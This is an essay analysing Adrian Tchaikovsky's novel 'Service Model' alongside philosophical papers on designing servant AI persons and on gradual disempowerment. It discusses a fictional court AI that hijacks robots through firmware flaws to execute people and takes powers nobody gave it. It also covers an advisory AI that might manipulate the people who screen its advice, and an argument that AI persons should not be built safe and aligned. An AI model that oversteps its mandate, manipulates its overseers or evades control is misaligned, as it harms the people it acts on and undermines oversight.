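The philosopher Steve Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve* (2011), argues that it could be acceptable even then. He imagines a Person-o-Matic, a machine that can build a person to almost any specification, and asks which people we may build with it. He starts with a person much like any human baby, which seems no worse than IVF combined with surrogacy. He then considers a person with an inborn love of mathematics or sculpture. Evolution might produce someone like that one day, and it would be odd to call the evolved sculptor free and an exact copy from the machine unfree. The same goes for a person who loves helping others.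 Petersen sees no reason why a built-in passion for laundry would make someone less free than an equally strong passion for sculpture.

Petersen doubts that a life of laundry is a poor one for someone who loves laundry, and he asks whom we would have wronged by creating such a launderer. He argues that it can't be the launderer, who would never have existed if we had pressed the sculptor button instead. But he admits that he sometimes can't shake the feeling that something is "ethically fishy", and he doesn't know whether this feeling is the start of a better objection or is more like being afraid of a glass bridge that you know is safe.

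His defence requires that the servants enjoy the work, and that nobody force them to continue if they reason their way out of wanting to. If the laundry runs out, we would owe them "some unnecessarily dirty clothes". Charles's master accidentally met this last obligation with the travelling suit.

In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) reply to Petersen with their own robot butler, Robo-Jeeves, who would gladly die to spare his owner a 1% risk of death and would burn off his own legs to make his owner smile. They stipulate that he has the same capacities as a human, so his life matters as much as his owner's, but his designers have made him unable to see this. Their main complaint is that he lacks self-respect. They think anyone who builds an AI with human moral status should give it a proper sense of its own worth.

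They also point out that Robo-Jeeves takes all his desires from his owner, Bertie Wooster. If Wooster suddenly died, Robo-Jeeves would have to reorganise everything he cared about, whereas if Wooster lost Robo-Jeeves, he would only have to mourn a butler. The first case is more or less the plot of *Service Model*.

Schwitzgebel and Garza also argue that such an AI should have time to explore other values and perhaps change its own. They compare two space probes that both fly happily into the Sun for science. One wakes up already wanting to do this, while the other grows up, goes to school and gradually chooses it. The two may be identical by the time they reach the Sun, but Schwitzgebel and Garza think the decision is more fully the second one's own. Petersen would presumably answer that humans don't choose their first desires either.

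Schwitzgebel goes further in a later paper, *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* (2025). He knows a man who has cleared up the student cafeteria at his university since the 1980s and enjoys it. Enjoying this work shows no lack of self-respect, but the man would leave if conditions got bad, and he wouldn't give up his motorcycle just because somebody else wanted it. A robot with the same attitude would sometimes put its own interests before ours, so it would be neither safe nor aligned. Schwitzgebel concludes that we shouldn't make an AI both safe and aligned if it has humanlike moral standing. He doesn't object to obedient machines that aren't conscious.

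Uncharles has enough pride to think a valet of his quality deserves another position, despite the murder. But he values himself as you might value an expensive appliance, and his pride doesn't stop him getting onto the conveyor. By Schwitzgebel and Garza's standard, if he is a person, his makers wronged him before he picked up the razor. He only gets a chance to explore other values because God kills his employer.

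Petersen's defence doesn't help Uncharles's makers much either. It applies only to a servant who enjoys the work and has plenty of it, and Uncharles claims to enjoy nothing and can't find work. His makers could hardly have foreseen the collapse, but they might have expected a robot to outlive an elderly master. They gave him a need that only a human could satisfy and made no provision for him being left without a master.

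All of this assumes that Uncharles is a person, and even Tchaikovsky won't say how much of a thinking being he is. Schwitzgebel and Garza's rule for such cases is to avoid creating an AI if it is unclear whether it would deserve the same moral consideration as a human. By that rule, nobody should have built Uncharles. Petersen could accept Uncharles's insistence that he is only a valet as a considered preference, but Schwitzgebel and Garza would want to know whether he could have given any other answer.

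## The court machine called God and the cause of the collapse

Uncharles leaves the manor to find out why he killed his master, and the Wonk wants to know why civilisation fell. God, a judicial computer that speaks through a puppet judge on mechanical arms, answers both questions in one conversation.

### God's account

God's account of the collapse begins with robots replacing workers because they were cheaper, quicker and, according to a passage on Goodreads' *Service Model Quotes* page, less likely to join a union. This needn't have hurt anyone, since the machines could produce everything the workers had. But those in power still judged people by what they produced and regarded anyone idle as a parasite on the state. They made no provision for the workers they had replaced, so more and more people had no job, income or function.

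Tchaikovsky shows an early stage of this in a short prequel, *Human Resources* (2025). Tim Stock, aged 23, is still a trainee when an investment firm called Holring and Baselard makes him its head of human resources. He has to dismiss twenty people in one round, although the firm is doing fine. A robot secretary assures him that it cares deeply about all its employees, but Stock realises that this care ends as soon as they stop being employees. Soon the firm has got rid of its managing director too, and Stock is the only human employee left, kept on because the machines need a person to watch them work.

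Later, floods, plagues and famines killed millions while the rich stayed in their manors, served by robots, according to *Service Model* (2025), a review in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Few people seem to have cared what happened to anyone else. At one point Uncharles hears an estimate of how the public reacted when a neighbouring economy collapsed, and it includes nobody who tried to help: 45% didn't know or thought the news was fake, 30% knew but didn't consider it their problem, 20% cheered it on or made money from it, and 5% helped to cause it.

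God took the last step in the collapse. Its makers had programmed it to enact justice according to their ideology, and it sentenced the surviving rich to death. It used the victims' own robots to carry out the sentences, controlling them through weaknesses in their firmware, the basic software that runs a device's hardware. Society had already broken down by then, so the executions made the collapse worse but didn't start it.

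It isn't clear how much each victim had done to deserve this. One line in the novel describes people who were "part of the problem" without actively harming anyone, because they benefited from harm others had done. If that was the charge, Charles's master may have been guilty of little more than living comfortably in his manor.

### Who killed the master

Uncharles thinks a defect made him kill his master, the Wonk thinks he chose to do it, and God says it controlled him from outside. God's word alone would be weak evidence, but God then takes control of Uncharles again in front of a witness and makes him strangle the Wonk. It loses control as soon as he cuts his communications. A defect or a wish to kill would have remained after the signal was cut. This only proves that God could have committed the first murder, but outside control also explains why Charles's recordings show him cutting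 his master's throat and contain no decision to do it.

The publisher's blurb on Goodreads partly reveals this by mentioning a "nasty little idea" downloaded into a robot's core programming. The phrase is slightly misleading, because God doesn't change what Charles wants. Charles intends to shave his master, and he still wants to serve him after the man is dead.

So the killing was a hijacking, and the valet's goals had nothing to do with it. Changing his goals would not have prevented the killing, because even the most devoted valet would have cut the same throat. Charles needed a security update. Dawn's reviewer quotes Uncharles's remark that "the end of civilisation has had a negative impact on scheduled updates".

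The cause of the collapse also undermines readings of the book as a robot uprising. On the book site Worlds Without End, a reader called spoltz (2024) summed up the plot as robots taking over the world and humankind falling. But the robots that killed their owners were being used as tools and were not rebelling. Spoltz is partly right, because one machine did decide to kill people, but humans had already done most of the damage themselves.

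The robots come closest to a revolt when Uncharles urges those from the waiting room to cut their communications too. He seems to appeal to their sense of duty, arguing that robots can do their jobs better if they control their own bodies. So the only robots that rebel do it to be more efficient, and they save a human's life.

### Malicious compliance

God calls its own conduct "malicious compliance", which means following an order exactly while knowing that the result will harm those who gave it. Workers who can't strike sometimes do this by carrying out all the safety checks that people normally skip. House and Charles follow orders just as strictly, but they don't mean any harm.

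God knew whom it was harming, since its victims came from the class whose values it was enforcing. It is less clear that it was obeying anyone. According to SuperSummary, God says it took its programming to a logical extreme because its creators' values permitted this. But a clerk can blame the rules only for what they require, not for his choice to do the cruellest thing they allow when they also allow kinder things. It is also hard to imagine rules that told a court to break into a valet's firmware. And God had hopes of its own, because it expected robots to develop a society by themselves once the humans were gone. Calling its actions "malicious compliance" puts the blame on God's makers, who deserve only part of it.

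God's failure differs from the others in the book because God understands its instructions perfectly and faithfully applies its makers' bad values. Diagnostics and the Library fail because whoever programmed them gave them the wrong instructions. A machine can also misread good instructions, as the librarians would have done if somebody had clearly told them to keep the books readable.

One way to tell these apart is to consider how the makers would react to the result. The people who programmed Diagnostics and the Library would admit a mistake, whereas people whose machine had misread good instructions would protest that they had never asked for this. Makers with bad values would be satisfied, and God's makers probably would have been, as long as it was sentencing other people. But few people were idler by the makers' own standard than Charles's master, and God only had to apply their contempt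 for idle people to the rich as well.

You could object that they obviously didn't want God to execute people like themselves. If they really believed that only other people deserve punishment, then God misread them. But people who believe that rarely say so openly, and God may have taken what they did say at face value.

The attack on the Wonk is harder to explain as faithful service to anyone's values. Her parents were robot programmers, so perhaps she benefited a little from the old order, but she is now a survivor in its ruins. On balance, God faithfully applies bad values, but it has also taken powers that nobody seems to have given it. Horton observes that God turns out to be no better than anyone else in this future, which is roughly what you would expect of a machine that learned justice from the people in charge. GeekDad's reviewer asks whether "hyper-focused tech-bros" are the right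 people to be creating our future. This matters most for a machine like God, because better engineering would only make it apply their values more reliably.

### Whether the robots were to blame

Tchaikovsky told Nautilus that he set the book up to look like a story about relying too much on technology, but that "the reason society fell in that book is not because the robots were there". He thinks the cause was people's priorities, such as whether they punish the guilty or protect the innocent. In a Goodreads review, the novelist K.J. Charles instead read the book as a furious demand that we stop handing over to machines everything that makes us human, and found it cathartic.

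God's account mostly supports Tchaikovsky, because the same robots could have fed and housed the people they replaced. The review in Dawn likewise blames the collapse on people who wanted more and more wealth and disregarded everyone else.

The killings, however, required robots that God could control from a distance and that stood next to its victims, in Charles's case with a razor. If the manors had employed human servants, God would have had to persuade each of them to commit murder, and many would have refused. The novel makes the same point about robot soldiers, whose great advantage is that they have no conscience to stop them from shooting the prisoners at the last moment. SelfAwarePatterns describes the book as a warning about where today's attitudes could lead "when they can be enforced with technology", and this description fits the evidence better than Tchaikovsky's own summary.

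An engineer who commented on that review, without having read the novel, blamed the design. Manufacturers use the Japanese term *poka-yoke* for designing things so that people can't easily make dangerous mistakes with them, and a robot that shaves people with an open blade goes against that principle. Charles would have found it much harder to kill someone with an electric razor. The engineer concluded that the failure had nothing to do with AI as such. That may be true, but a society that puts a remotely controllable robot in every bedroom makes itself much easier to attack, whatever its priorities.

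### When nobody needs the workers

The robots also contributed to the collapse earlier, by removing the need for human workers. As long as the rich needed other people's work, they couldn't abandon those people without suffering themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about real AI. Reviewers of the novel don't seem to have made this comparison, so it rests only on the similarity between the two texts.

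Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions can't function without human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for more than a century. If AI does the work instead, most people lose their wages and with them their influence as consumers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to give its citizens a say, and companies can use their growing wealth to stop anyone from reversing the process. No AI has to seek power for this to happen. They also argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it.

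Holring and Baselard fits this description closely. All its machines do their jobs, and many of its shareholders send robots to listen to the firm's robots. The firm looks after people only while it employs them. Nothing obliges it to do more, because lawmakers have slashed workplace protections.

God blames an ideology and the people who held it, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think competition would push out even decision-makers who wanted to keep humans involved. If they are right, a society can't wait indefinitely to get its priorities right, because people who have lost their economic importance may no longer be able to set them.

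*Position* (2026) proposes taxing AI by the token (the small unit of text that language models process) and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive. As a warning, it points to oil states that don't depend on their citizens' labour, and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend a good deal of their oil money on their citizens while allowing them little political power. So a state that doesn't need people's work may still look after them, and the people in power in *Service Model* could have done the same.

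Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, when you would expect serious conflict. God's version of history has the same gap, because the people it describes as abandoned do very little about it.

### Governing from behind a curtain

The Wonk and Uncharles could have destroyed God, but they destroy only its transmitters. Publishers Weekly sees this part of the book as a quest for justice that turns into an appreciation of mercy. In one speech, a character argues that justice means whatever humans want it to mean, and that "kind and ordered" would be a better goal.

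Leaving God without transmitters is also a sensible precaution, because it killed by remote control and can no longer do so. It probably knows more than anyone else about how the old society worked, so its advice may be useful, and the Wonk and Uncharles check its answers before using them. If sparing God proves to be a mistake, they can presumably still destroy it later.

The screening is weaker than it looks, though. If God can only affect the world through the people who read its advice, it has a strong reason to manipulate them. They would notice if it recommended an execution, but they might miss the flaw in a reasonable-looking plan for rebuilding a city. Any robot that hasn't cut its communications also still has the firmware weakness, so somebody else with a transmitter might exploit it. Transmitters can't be very hard to get, since the Wonk made her own in the wasteland.

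The curtain is more troubling. The visiting robots accept the Wonk's guidance because they think it comes from a powerful AI. This gets things done, but it encourages them to trust anything that presents itself as one, which is how Uncharles got into trouble when God offered him work. It also makes the Wonk unaccountable, since robots that don't know she exists can't ask whether her decisions serve her own interests. She appears to mean well, but the same arrangement would have suited Doctor Washburn. The construction robots are also preparing homes for humans, so someone will eventually have to tell the new residents who is in charge.

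The epilogue reverses the arrangement in *Human Resources*, where the machines run everything and keep one human for appearances. Now a human is in charge and keeps up the appearance of a machine. Keith Law notes that Uncharles's solution ultimately needs a human to intervene. Brikman found the social commentary in the ending interesting but a bit weaker than the rest of the book. Tchaikovsky treats the curtain as a *Wizard of Oz* joke, so he may not mean the arrangement as a serious proposal for government.

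### Whether the story is too contrived

Some readers don't accept any of this as a warning, because they think Tchaikovsky arranged the world to suit his points. Horton found the time span unconvincing and called the book "a bit tendentious", and Broken Engines likened it unflatteringly to *The Pilgrim's Progress*. Law noticed that Uncharles survives a couple of dangers only because he has to get to the next part of the plot.

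Other readers don't mind. Nataliya agreed that the worldbuilding isn't airtight and serves to make a point, but counted this as a strength. K.J. Charles compared the book to eighteenth-century satire, which is also episodic and openly allegorical. Neither the lucky escapes nor the time span weakens God's argument about work and abandonment.

Ian Payton, another Goodreads reviewer, raised a more serious problem, though he forgave it. The robots cope with the ambiguity of a valet's work, yet one of them has waited years to greet guests because nobody told it how long to wait. Tchaikovsky makes his robots about as literal as each scene needs, so they are poor evidence of how real machines would behave.

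The account of the collapse has a different weakness. The novel never shows the collapse, so readers depend on the explanation given by God, who has killed a great many people and argues that they deserved it. The prequel helps because Stock sees the early stages himself.

Still, the comparison with *The Pilgrim's Progress* is a little unfair. Bunyan names his characters after what they stand for, so readers know what to think of Mr Worldly Wiseman. Tchaikovsky offers two wrong explanations of the murder before the right one, and one of them comes from the Wonk, whom most readers will probably like and trust. But Trish, another Goodreads reviewer, had worked out both big revelations almost from the start.
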